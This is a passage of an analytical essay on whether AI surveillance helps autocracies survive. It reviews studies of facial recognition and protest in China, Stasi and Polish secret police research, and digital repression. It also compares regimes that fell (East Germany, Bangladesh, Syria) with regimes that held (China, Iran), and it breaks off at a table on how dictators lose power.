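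When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer new officers and put a larger share of those hires in desk jobs. This change in hiring suggests that departments didn't buy the technology only to look modern.

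Unrest leads police to buy more AI, so the researchers couldn't measure its effect simply by counting protests in places that had more of it. Instead, they used the weather, which affects protests but is outside police control. They used an algorithm to search 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, for combinations that predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

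Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather added about 15 incidents for every 20 it would normally add. The table compares this with the effects of other purchases.

| What local agencies had bought more of | Reduction in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | about 25% |
| Facial recognition and cameras for the police | about 60% |
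| Cameras alone | no clear reduction |
| Facial recognition for other bodies, such as hospitals and schools | about 5%, which could be chance |

The last row suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run cities, since those would also buy AI for their hospitals. The result for cameras alone suggests that identification software matters more than the sight of a camera. This points to detection as the mechanism, although people may also fear a camera more if they know it can recognise them.

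The 25% estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The estimate also applies only to the extra unrest that comes with protest-friendly weather. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference, and more of both facial recognition and cameras went with more unrest, perhaps because troubled places had bought more of them. Only a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, but the results were similar for all three types.

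Police couldn't control the weather, but they did decide what to buy, and a force that reacted to unrest by buying AI may also have recruited informers or trained its officers better. Beraja and colleagues found that none of past unrest, police hiring or local politicians' career ambitions explained the result, but they couldn't test every possibility. The contracts also show what an agency ordered but not how officers used it, and some of the companies make hardware as well as software.

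The study's other half is about the companies. Within two years of signing a first police contract after unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. One reason may be access to government data. For example, a 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

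Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, their purchases improve the technology, and better technology suppresses unrest. This could make a regime more durable. But the number of products is weak evidence of how much surveillance improves. The cycle also starts with unrest, so it might slow down if surveillance succeeded.

The study can't show whether AI prolongs a regime, because every prefecture was under the same national regime, which survived the whole period. Fewer local incidents might prevent a national cascade, or might make no difference if the main danger is a split among the leaders. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

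The data also end before the blank-paper protests of 2022, which spread despite heavy surveillance. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that incidents recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have kept rising as surveillance has deepened. This doesn't contradict the weather study, because dissent might have risen faster without AI, and the monitor may have become better at finding incidents. But if the rise is real, surveillance hasn't offset the growth in whatever drives people to protest. Carrozza and colleagues point to grievances such as unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water, which surveillance doesn't remove.

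### More arrests and less welfare

Researchers can't tell from a fall in unrest how the police achieved it. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines how Chinese county governments changed their behaviour when they received new surveillance systems under the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme.

The first phase, completed in some places by 2005, connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the police at home, who sent officers to stop them. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

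Xu compared changes in counties that had completed a surveillance system with changes in the other counties over the same years. For example, if security spending rose by 20% in the first group and 12% in the second, Xu would attribute the extra 8 percentage points to surveillance. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible because their trends had been similar beforehand.

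Counties that had completed the first phase spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. In counties with the new cameras, political detentions rose by about 0.1 a year per county. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. The detention counts are low because they come from human rights groups' lists, which include only the cases those groups learned about, some 4,500 between 2006 and 2017.

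Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. The average county's welfare budget was about 31 million yuan a year lower than expected, while its security budget was about 29 million yuan higher. Counties with the new cameras also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected. Welfare spending didn't shrink in absolute terms, and there was no clear effect on education.

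Xu's explanation is that a ruler who can't tell radicals from moderates has to keep large numbers of people content, for example with pensions and hospitals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. If this is right, surveillance replaces some of the consent that the government used to win through this spending. Such a government would depend more on its surveillance, and people would have more to complain about if the surveillance ever failed.

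Xu measured arrests and budgets but did not measure protests. The police may have caught more organisers, or they may have started arresting people for less serious acts. Xu thinks the first is more likely because most of those arrested for their online activity had tried to mobilise others.

The gap in detentions between counties with and without the cameras had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had succeeded and the second that it was becoming less effective, but the data can't distinguish between them.

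Much of the first phase consisted of matching names in databases and searching for keywords, so Xu's results partly reflect digital surveillance in general. Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI can predict dissent on a large scale, but they accept that in the short run it can chill speech and identify opponents. The Chinese studies are broadly consistent with this.

### Informers in East Germany and Poland

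Secret police forces that relied on people have a longer record than AI surveillance. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that East Germany had one Stasi spy for every 66 citizens.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates the effects of Stasi surveillance by comparing places that had different numbers of spies. The places were near each other but on opposite sides of an administrative border, so they were probably alike in most other ways. After German reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed.

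Lichter and colleagues still found damage to trust after the East German state had disappeared. Distrust should help a government that fears protest, but it wasn't enough to keep that regime in power.

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) used declassified files to find out where communist Poland's secret police officers had worked. Communities with more officers were more likely to organise protests but engaged in less sabotage. In a commentary for the Mail & Guardian, Krakowski described the same pattern in the strikes and rallies of the 1980s, when the trade union Solidarity led the opposition.

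The obvious objection is that the state sent officers to rebellious places. Hager and Krakowski tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor assumed to affect protest only through the number of officers in a place. The result is only as reliable as that assumption. In 2024, they also published a correction of three errors in the article, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

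If the finding is right, the difference between protest and sabotage may partly explain it. A small group can carry out sabotage in secret, and one informer can expose it. A strike happens in the open, so it depends less on secrecy. Surveillance can even encourage people to take a public stand, because where anyone might be an informer, joining a strike is a way to show your colleagues that you aren't one.

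Resentment may matter too, since anger at being watched can make people more willing to protest even as fear deters them. The effect probably depends on how strong the opposition already is. Poland's Solidarity had about ten million members at its peak, far more than the police could arrest.

Digital surveillance may anger people less than informers do. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (2023), Xu gave college students in two regions of China different information about how surveillance works. Digital surveillance was less likely than in-person surveillance to undermine their trust in other people. Xu argues that it offends people less because no person intrudes into their private lives.

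This would help explain why facial recognition reduced unrest in China while secret police officers seem to have increased it in Poland. It would also make the Polish backlash a poor guide to the effects of AI surveillance. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including the country, the decade and the strength of the opposition, and students who read about surveillance may react differently from people who have lived with it for years.

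### Does digital repression keep dictatorships in power?

Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world that fell between 2001 and 2017 with those that survived. They measured digital repression by combining experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing popular platforms with state-controlled ones. Only social media monitoring is surveillance, and none of the six is facial recognition, so the study is indirect evidence about AI surveillance.

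In a typical year, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest. When a regime increased its digital repression by one unit, which is slightly more than one standard deviation, that chance fell by 4 to 6 percentage points.

After a fraudulent election in 2013, Cambodia's government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for online opposition. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against protesters, so the decline can't be attributed to digital repression alone.

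The results for regime survival are much less clear. On average, a dictatorship had a 3.7% chance of collapsing in a given year. The chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower for regimes with one unit more digital repression than others. If digital repression caused the whole difference, it would raise a regime's expected life from 27 years to about 42, which is a large gain but far short of lock-in.

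There are good reasons to doubt that digital repression caused the difference. Frantz and colleagues found that increasing digital repression within a regime had almost no effect on its risk of collapse. The difference between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods. Rich, well-organised dictatorships may be better at both controlling the internet and staying in power. The researchers adjusted for income and regime type, but such adjustments are never complete.

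The size of the difference is also suspicious. A fall of 4 to 6 points in the chance of protest is a reduction of about a tenth at most, whereas a fall of 1.3 points in the hazard rate is a reduction of about a third. Protests directly toppled only 23% of the dictatorships that fell in this period, so preventing a tenth of protests could hardly prevent a third of all collapses unless digital repression stopped the most dangerous protests or also protected rulers in other ways.

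The finding of no effect within regimes isn't conclusive either. Only 41 dictatorships collapsed during the 17 years, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The study provides much stronger support for the claim that digital repression reduces protest than for the claim that it prolongs regimes.

It also found that when a regime increased its digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase too, which suggests that digital tools don't replace violence. Frantz and colleagues think this is because better information helps a government find the people it wants to hurt. In Egypt, for example, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it found to decide whom to arrest.

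### Why nonviolent campaigns succeed less often

Nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence have failed more often since 2010, as we would expect if surveillance makes regimes safer. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that more than 40% of these campaigns succeeded in each decade from the 1960s until about 2010, including 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, less than 34% have succeeded.

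Digital surveillance is one possible reason, since movements that organise online leave records that the police can use. But Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign at its peak involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010. Movements have also relied more on street marches and less on strikes, which put more economic pressure on a government. More movements have had a violent fringe that puts off other supporters.

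Surveillance could have made campaigns smaller by frightening people away, but participation began to decline in the 2000s, before facial recognition was widely used. Social media may also have made it easier to start a campaign without first building an organisation to sustain it, which would produce more campaigns and more failures.

More nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer governments fell. For example, ten governments fall if half of 20 campaigns succeed or if a quarter of 40 do. According to Frantz and colleagues, protests toppled 23% of the dictatorships that fell after 2000, up from 16% of those that fell between 1946 and 2000.

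### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Statistics like these provide little information about what happens to people whom an algorithm flags. The best evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government began interning Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a large scale in 2017. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about residents and flags people for officers to investigate.

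For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the phone app that connected officers to the platform. The platform collected data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and officials who visited people's homes. The data included a person's blood type, car, electricity use, travel and relatives abroad. The platform could flag people for using too much electricity, avoiding their front door or having certain messaging apps.

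Some of this surveillance needed little AI. One rule required officers to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Such rules are easy to write and flag many harmless people, such as those who borrow a relative's car.

In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. The authorities detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention. These figures come from internal police bulletins that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the China Cables, a set of leaked files.

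This rate shows how readily officials acted on the list, but not how accurate the list was. The bulletin doesn't report how many of these people had planned any resistance, but most were probably harmless, since real threats are rare in any population.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the platform with five other AI systems, including British facial recognition vans and an American network of number-plate readers. It finds similar features behind abuses in democracies and autocracies. Governments used administrative data for policing, systems recorded traits such as ethnicity, and officials ignored rules requiring a human to check the results. A more accurate algorithm would not fix this last problem, because officers were not using their power to overrule the algorithm.

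Leaked documents of this kind are strong evidence of intent, stronger than purchase contracts. Officials wrote the bulletins for each other, not for the public, and recorded in them what the police were told to do and how many people they detained.

Neither kind of document can show how much protest a system prevented, because that depends on what would have happened without the system. This is especially hard to judge in Xinjiang because, while the platform was operating, the government also interned perhaps a million people, built thousands of small police stations and sent officials to stay in Uyghur homes. These measures could have suppressed protest even if the platform had flagged people at random. Local officials can also exaggerate in internal reports, since they want to impress their superiors.

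### Facial recognition at the Delhi protests of 2026

India has competitive elections, but its police have used similar technology against protesters. In May 2026 the authorities cancelled the results of the national medical school entrance exam, which more than 2 million students had taken, because the paper had probably leaked. In June, tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, to demand the education minister's resignation.

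Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, report that police at the site used a van with eight cameras to compare the faces of people passing by with police databases. The police also had drones, a permanent surveillance tower, photographers working for them and at least one officer in camera-equipped glasses.

William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who often attended, told Inzamam and Kar that he always felt watched and that he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising them from footage. If the students were on their way to a protest, this was preventive repression. But Tharien said the police recognised them by details such as their bags and masks, so officers may have been comparing images by eye rather than using facial recognition.

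One witness's account shows that such detentions probably happened, but not how common they were. The surveillance didn't prevent a large protest, since the demonstrations lasted for weeks and protesters marched towards parliament on 20 July. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the surveillance, or how many did so because the police were also using tear gas, pellet guns and bamboo sticks.

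That month, a public interest case brought the surveillance at Jantar Mantar before the Delhi High Court. Kava and Karunakaran reported for The News Minute that India has no law specifically governing facial recognition. The effect on protest may not appear until after the demonstrations, because the police can keep the footage and use it to identify people who join later ones.

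## Surveillance states that fell and surveillance states that held

Statistical studies can show whether surveillance reduces protest on average, but not why a particular government fell or survived. The governments of East Germany, Bangladesh and Syria all watched their people closely and still lost power, while those of China and Iran survived large protests. A useful comparison covers what each state could see, what it knew beforehand, what it did with that knowledge and what decided the outcome.

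### East Germany, 1989

By 1988 the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees, according to the BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's files after reunification. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that a historian had raised the estimate of how many informers the Stasi had in 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. In a country of 16 million, that is one employee or informer for every 57 people, a slightly higher proportion than the older estimate of one for every 66.

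The Stasi used this network of informers, along with paper files, to identify the opposition. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, 60 of whom it considered the hard core. The 2,500 were about one in 6,400 East Germans, nearly as rare as the one-in-10,000 first movers in the earlier example.

The Stasi also saw discontent spreading. On 10 June 1989, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, warned all its units of growing protests in East Germany against the crackdown in Beijing (Mielke, 1989, *Secret Instructions by State Security (MfS) Chief Erich Mielke*). In a letter about the same weeks, he connected the opposition at home with the reforms in Poland, Hungary and the Soviet Union, according to the Stasi Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents.

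Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen* covers a meeting between Stasi head Erich Mielke and his district chiefs on 31 August 1989. Mielke asked one of them whether "17 June", a repeat of the 1953 revolt, would break out tomorrow. The officer replied that it wouldn't, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. The Leipzig chief reported that the mood was bad but the regime was firmly in control. Less than six weeks later, 70,000 people marched through Leipzig.

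The Stasi therefore knew that people were unhappy and who the organisers were, but not how many others would join once it seemed safe. Most of those people had not yet done anything an informer could report.

The party leadership also made poor use of the Stasi's intelligence. Erich Honecker, who led the party until October, said after his fall that he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could read the same things in the Western media. At a Politburo meeting on 5 September, Mielke himself suggested that theoretical arguments could still win over the Hungarian government, which was letting East Germans escape to the West. The Center for History and New Media presents this as a sign of how detached the ageing leaders were.

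They were still engaged enough to prepare for violence. On 8 October Mielke ordered the Stasi to push back all actions against the regime and get ready for harder clashes, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen*. The next evening about 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in Leipzig. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief there, called Egon Krenz, a senior Politburo member in Berlin, to ask what to do. By the time Krenz rang back, Hackenberg had told the forces to act only in self-defence and most of the march was over.

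Moscow's stance made a crackdown less attractive. Soviet tanks had ended the revolt of 1953. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, but they stayed in their barracks. At the meeting on 5 September, the Politburo heard that the Soviet foreign minister had turned down its request for a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Krenz later told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that Gorbachev's visit in October had led the Politburo to start discussing a change of course, according to a record of their conversation published by the Center for History and New Media.

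The Stasi's reports on the public mood did have one effect on the leadership. Mielke, the head of the Stasi, used them to help remove Honecker, the leader they were supposed to protect. On 16 October he sent Krenz a report on how badly people had received a Politburo statement. Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz* explains that this was meant to strengthen Krenz's position. The next day Krenz's group in the Politburo toppled Honecker, and Mielke joined in calling for his resignation.

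### Bangladesh, August 2024

Bangladesh under Sheikh Hasina, prime minister since 2009, had much more modern tools. Its National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre could intercept phone calls, text messages and internet traffic.

The protests that ended her rule were public from the start. In July 2024 students demonstrated against a court ruling that restored a 30% quota of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Their leaders spoke to journalists under their own names, so the government didn't need to intercept anything to identify them. In late July detectives held six of the leaders for several days. While in custody, the six read out a statement calling off the protests, but other students continued them.

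The government had also shut down the internet on 18 July. Broadband came back after about five days and mobile data after ten. The shutdown made it harder to organise and to share videos of the killings, but it also cut off much of the traffic that the monitoring centre was there to read, so the government lost some of its own information.

Meanwhile, the security forces fired on the crowds. UN investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, a period that includes the ten days after Hasina's fall. The killings turned a dispute about jobs into a demand that Hasina resign. On the evening of 4 August the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and his generals decided that soldiers would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. The next day crowds marched on Hasina's residence and she fled to India.

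Hasina fell because the army would not obey her. She knew about the protests and was willing to use force to the end. The monitoring centre had recorded some of her own calls, and prosecutors used one, in which she authorised lethal weapons, as evidence against her. The trial ended in November 2025 with a death sentence in her absence.

### Syria, December 2024

Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria had four main intelligence agencies that watched the public, the army and each other. After the regime fell, people who entered the agencies' offices found rooms full of paper files, including reports by informers on neighbours and relatives.

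The threat came from outside the area these agencies controlled. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group, ruled most of Idlib province in the north-west, where it had trained an army for years. In October 2024, people were already talking publicly about an offensive against Aleppo, and Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing rebel territory. The group and its allies attacked on 27 November, took most of Aleppo within four days, and took Damascus on 8 December.

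In between, much of the army abandoned its posts. Conscripts earned the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, and many took off their uniforms and went home. On 4 December Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but Hama fell the next day. His allies could no longer rescue him as they had after 2011. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him.

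The collapse looked like a cascade among soldiers, in which each unit that fled made it more dangerous and more pointless for the next one to stay. Assad's agencies had spied on the army for decades and could easily have learned from any officer that morale was poor, but knowing this didn't make soldiers willing to fight.

Syria's fall is the weakest of the three as evidence about surveillance and protest, because an armed force brought down the regime. It shows that surveillance of civilians does little to protect a government from an attack by people it doesn't govern. When the same regime faced mass protest in 2011, it survived through killing and foreign help.

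### China, November 2022

China's blank-paper protests began after a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people on 24 November 2022. Many believed that the city's Covid lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, but officials denied this. That weekend crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without forbidden words. Most demanded an end to lockdowns, though some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

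The government had plenty of warning that lockdowns were unpopular. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in October, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge had attacked surveillance and the "dictator". Carrozza and colleagues report that smaller protests against the lockdowns had been growing for months despite the censorship. They add that censorship can itself draw attention, since people who see a post disappear learn that it was important. The police still seem to have been surprised by how quickly the protests spread between cities.

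Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. By Monday they had filled the protest sites with officers, who stopped passers-by and searched their phones for foreign apps. The police also telephoned or visited people who had attended. Many of these people had worn masks, but lawyers who advised some of them believed that the police had found them through the location of their phones, and cameras may have helped too.

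On 7 December the government announced the largest easing of Covid restrictions since the pandemic began. Officials stopped talking of a "people's war" against the virus and began reassuring the public that it had become milder. But the regime stayed in power, and it went on detaining protesters and suppressed any public commemoration of the protests.

It is hard to say how much the protests contributed to the change. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading despite the lockdowns, and the economy was suffering. It is also unclear what ended the protests. The large gatherings had mostly stopped before 7 December, which suggests that policing was enough in the short term, but people might have protested again if the lockdowns had continued through the winter.

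The protests never got far enough to test whether the police would fire on large crowds. Because the state could find participants later, it didn't have to choose between shooting them on the spot and letting them go unpunished. East Germany's leaders came much closer to facing that choice on 9 October 1989.

### Iran's cameras and the headscarf

In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died in custody after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Security forces killed 551 people and arrested about 20,000 during the protests that followed, according to the UN figures in *The Islamic Republic's War on Iranians*. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that experts disagree about whether the police used facial recognition against these protests. Cameras certainly became important afterward.

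Amnesty International reported that, according to officials, Iranian police sent almost a million warning texts in the two months to 14 June 2023 to women whom cameras had recorded in their cars without a headscarf. Over three months, police confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 "repeat offenders" to the judiciary. UN News (2025) describes Nazer, an app that lets vetted members of the public report a woman they have just seen without a headscarf.

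These figures show that identifying people is much easier than punishing them. The police referred roughly four women to the judiciary for every thousand texts they sent. To punish everyone the cameras caught, Iran would have needed far more courts and prisons, or a penalty it could apply automatically.

The texts didn't stop women from going out bareheaded. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the morality police had disappeared from the streets and the texts had ended, after a 12-day war with Israel that June. In mid-2026 a Tehran resident told RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that she hadn't seen a patrol in a very long time. The law still stands, and government offices and some religious sites enforce it. Analysts think the government was avoiding another confrontation and had not changed its mind.

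The authorities have since concentrated on businesses. Closing a café is much easier than arresting all its bareheaded customers. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, August 2026) counted reports of closures in half a dozen cities. It also notes that the Supreme National Security Council, the body responsible for security policy, had halted a tougher hijab law that parliament approved in 2024. A café owner told DW that the state expected him to turn away women who walked bareheaded in the street outside.

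Here the state could detect the offence and often identify the offender, yet it largely stopped enforcing the rule. The simulated ruler in Daymude and colleagues' model similarly returns to tolerance when mild punishments fail to change a bold population's behaviour. The case matters for value lock-in because the regime has stayed in power while one of its best-known rules has lapsed in practice. The lapse may be temporary. A Tehran woman in her 60s told Karimi and Lister that nobody had expected the state to succeed in imposing headscarves after the 1979 revolution either.

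### Iran's uprising of January 2026

Protests over the economy broke out in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and quickly spread to all 31 provinces. By then the state had FindFace, a facial recognition system made by the Russian company NtechLab. For *Eyes of Iran*, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) obtained leaked contracts for the system, including one from 2021 that covered 200 cameras and cost about €180,000. NtechLab claimed in its brochure that FindFace could find a face in a database of 500 million in under a second. The software could also list people who often appeared near a target, and it could search old footage, so the police could arrest protesters weeks after a march.

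Nobody has shown that the police used FindFace in January. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who studied the documents, assumes they did because the state was using everything it had. Protesters evidently feared cameras of some kind, since videos show them covering their faces and smashing cameras.

The cameras didn't keep people at home. Millions took to the streets on the evening of 8 January as the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses saw them fire rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds.

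The official death toll was 3,117. A rights group that the UN investigators considered credible put it at more than 7,000, and early estimates in *Eyes of Iran* exceed 30,000. The communications shutdown is one reason the estimates differ so much. Even the lowest figure is more than five times the number of protesters killed in 2022.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that extreme violence, rather than technology, saved the regime. That seems right about the critical days, though surveillance may have mattered more later. The same rights group estimated that the authorities had arrested over 50,000 people by mid-February. The UN report doesn't say how the police found them, and informers, confessions and videos that protesters posted could account for many of the arrests.

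### Where Iran stands in late 2026

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The US president, Donald Trump, called on Iranians to take over their government, but no successful uprising followed. On the morning of 1 March, the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, sent a text warning that they would treat any disruption as cooperation with the enemy.

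A week after the strike, Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. He hasn't appeared in public since. In July, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) pointed out in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that he had not even sent a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. In August he put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council. By December, Azizi (2026) judged in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba was consolidating power through written orders and trusted deputies. A ceasefire has been in place since April, but the United States is still blockading Iranian ports and Iran is keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed.

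Inside Iran, the state has kept searching for January's protesters. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) draws on more than 75 interviews and describes the fiercest repression in decades. State television broadcasts confessions and news of executions. Officers have visited the family of a student in Istanbul over her Instagram posts. Many Iranians said people tempted to protest were now too afraid to do so. Amnesty International counted more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests since the war began.

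Iran executed at least 2,003 people in the year to October, 29% more than in the year before, according to Iran International's *Iran executed over 2,000 people in past year, rights group says* (2026). The count covers all crimes, not only dissent. Of the executions that rights groups recorded in 2025, 48% were for drug offences and 3% for security charges such as "enmity against God". But the publicity around executions can frighten people whatever the charge.

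Iran's Islamic Republic has survived mass protest, the killing of its leader and months of bombardment within a year. It has done so with prisons, executions and machine guns. Syria's regime survived the years after 2011 in much the same way without modern AI, so Iran's survival is weak evidence that facial recognition keeps regimes in power.

### Ignorance or unwillingness?

| Case | What the state knew beforehand | What it did | What decided the outcome |
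|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1989 | The organisers and the bad mood, but not how many would march | Prepared for violence, then held back | No order to shoot, no help from Moscow |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | The student leaders | Detained leaders, cut the internet, shot protesters | The army refused to fire |
| Syria, 2024 | Signs of a coming offensive | Bombed rebel areas, raised soldiers' pay | The army didn't fight and allies didn't rescue it |
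| China, 2022 | Months of anger about lockdowns | Filled the streets with police, traced participants, ended lockdowns | The police obeyed and the main grievance disappeared |
| Iran, 2026 | Anger about the economy, possibly more | Cut communications, killed thousands | The security forces obeyed |

All three governments that fell had time to act after the danger was obvious. East Germany had two weeks between the first large Leipzig march and 9 October, Bangladesh had three weeks of open violence, and Syria had eleven days. None had foreseen how quickly its position would collapse, but ignorance wasn't the main reason any of them fell. In each case, the security forces or their commanders didn't use their weapons at the decisive moment.

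Better information might have helped the party earlier. If the Stasi had known in August how many people in Leipzig were ready to march, the party could have opened the borders sooner or filled the city with police before anyone saw a crowd of 5,000. But the Leipzig police arrested dozens of people on 11 September outside the church where the marches began, and the marches grew anyway.

The rulers' ignorance about their own enforcers may have done more damage. Hasina and Assad both seem to have counted on soldiers who then let them down. Soldiers have as much reason as anyone to hide their doubts, so the dictator's dilemma applies to them too. Gehlbach and colleagues' model leaves this out by assuming that a ruler who mobilises the security forces always wins.

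Five cases can't establish a rule, and the pattern is partly true by definition, because a government whose forces obey it to the end is hard to overthrow through street protests. It is still evidence against the simple version of premise 1, in which hidden dissent surfaces and the regime falls. Dissent also surfaced in China and Iran, but those regimes held.

### What the fallen regimes can tell us about AI

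East Germany used card indexes, Syria relied heavily on paper, and Bangladesh could intercept calls in 2024 but had no language models reading all of them. The reasons these regimes fell determine how much we can infer from them about a state with the AI of 2026.

Knowing who their opponents were didn't save the East German or Bangladeshi governments. The Stasi and the Bangladeshi police had already identified the leading activists, which is the task that AI is supposed to make possible. An AI system that produced the same list more cheaply would have changed little by October 1989 or August 2024.

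These cases are poor evidence about deterrence. Someone who joined the 70,000 in Leipzig could hope to stay anonymous, because the Stasi could not identify everyone in a crowd at night. In a city with facial recognition and phone tracking, that person would have to expect a police visit the following week, however large the crowd. Because crowds would offer less protection, what Granovetter calls people's thresholds for joining would be higher, and the first Monday marches might have stayed small. Millions of Iranians marched anyway in 2026, but nobody knows how many others stayed home because of the cameras, and Iran's system was much less extensive than China's.

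AI could also make a regime less dependent on its forces' willingness to shoot protesters. If the state can identify protesters and arrest them one by one afterwards, it asks less of its police. The armies of Bangladesh and Syria might have stopped defending their governments anyway, but fewer crises would reach the point where a regime's survival depends on its army.

### The cases that leave no record

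All five cases were drawn from regimes that faced a crisis serious enough to attract journalists and historians, which makes them a misleading sample. Suppose that without surveillance, a group of countries would have 100 uprisings, and half would succeed. If surveillance prevents 90 of them, and half of the remaining 10 succeed, a historian who studied only the uprisings that took place would find a 50% success rate both with and without surveillance. The historian might conclude that surveillance made no difference, even though it reduced the number of fallen governments from 50 to 5.

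Surveillance states without uprisings get much less attention. North Korea watches its people at least as closely as East Germany did, and the Kim family has ruled it since 1948 without any known mass uprising. But nobody can tell how much of this stability is due to surveillance, since the government also controls food, travel and news, and punishes whole families for one member's offence.

The label "held" is also provisional, and it applies to China and Iran only as of December 2026. A comparison written in 1960 would have counted East Germany among the regimes that survived an uprising, and one written in 2020 would have counted Syria, but both regimes later fell.

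Historians also have more access to the records of surveillance states that fell than to those of states that held. They can read Mielke's questions to his generals because his ministry fell and its archive opened. If the Chinese police stopped a hundred protests last year before anyone left home, the records will probably stay closed for as long as the party rules.

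## How insiders end autocracies, and whether AI could replace them

In East Germany, Bangladesh and Syria, the regime fell once its own forces stopped defending it. Insiders also cause most of the less famous irregular removals of dictators. This is a problem for premise 3, that no other route to the regime's fall stays open, because cameras that watch the public don't stop a general from planning a coup. But AI might let a ruler watch the generals too, or rule without them.

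### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by irregular means, a category that excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. The evidence was clear enough to classify 303 of the cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
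|---|---|---|
| Coup (forced removal by regime insiders) | 205 | 68% |
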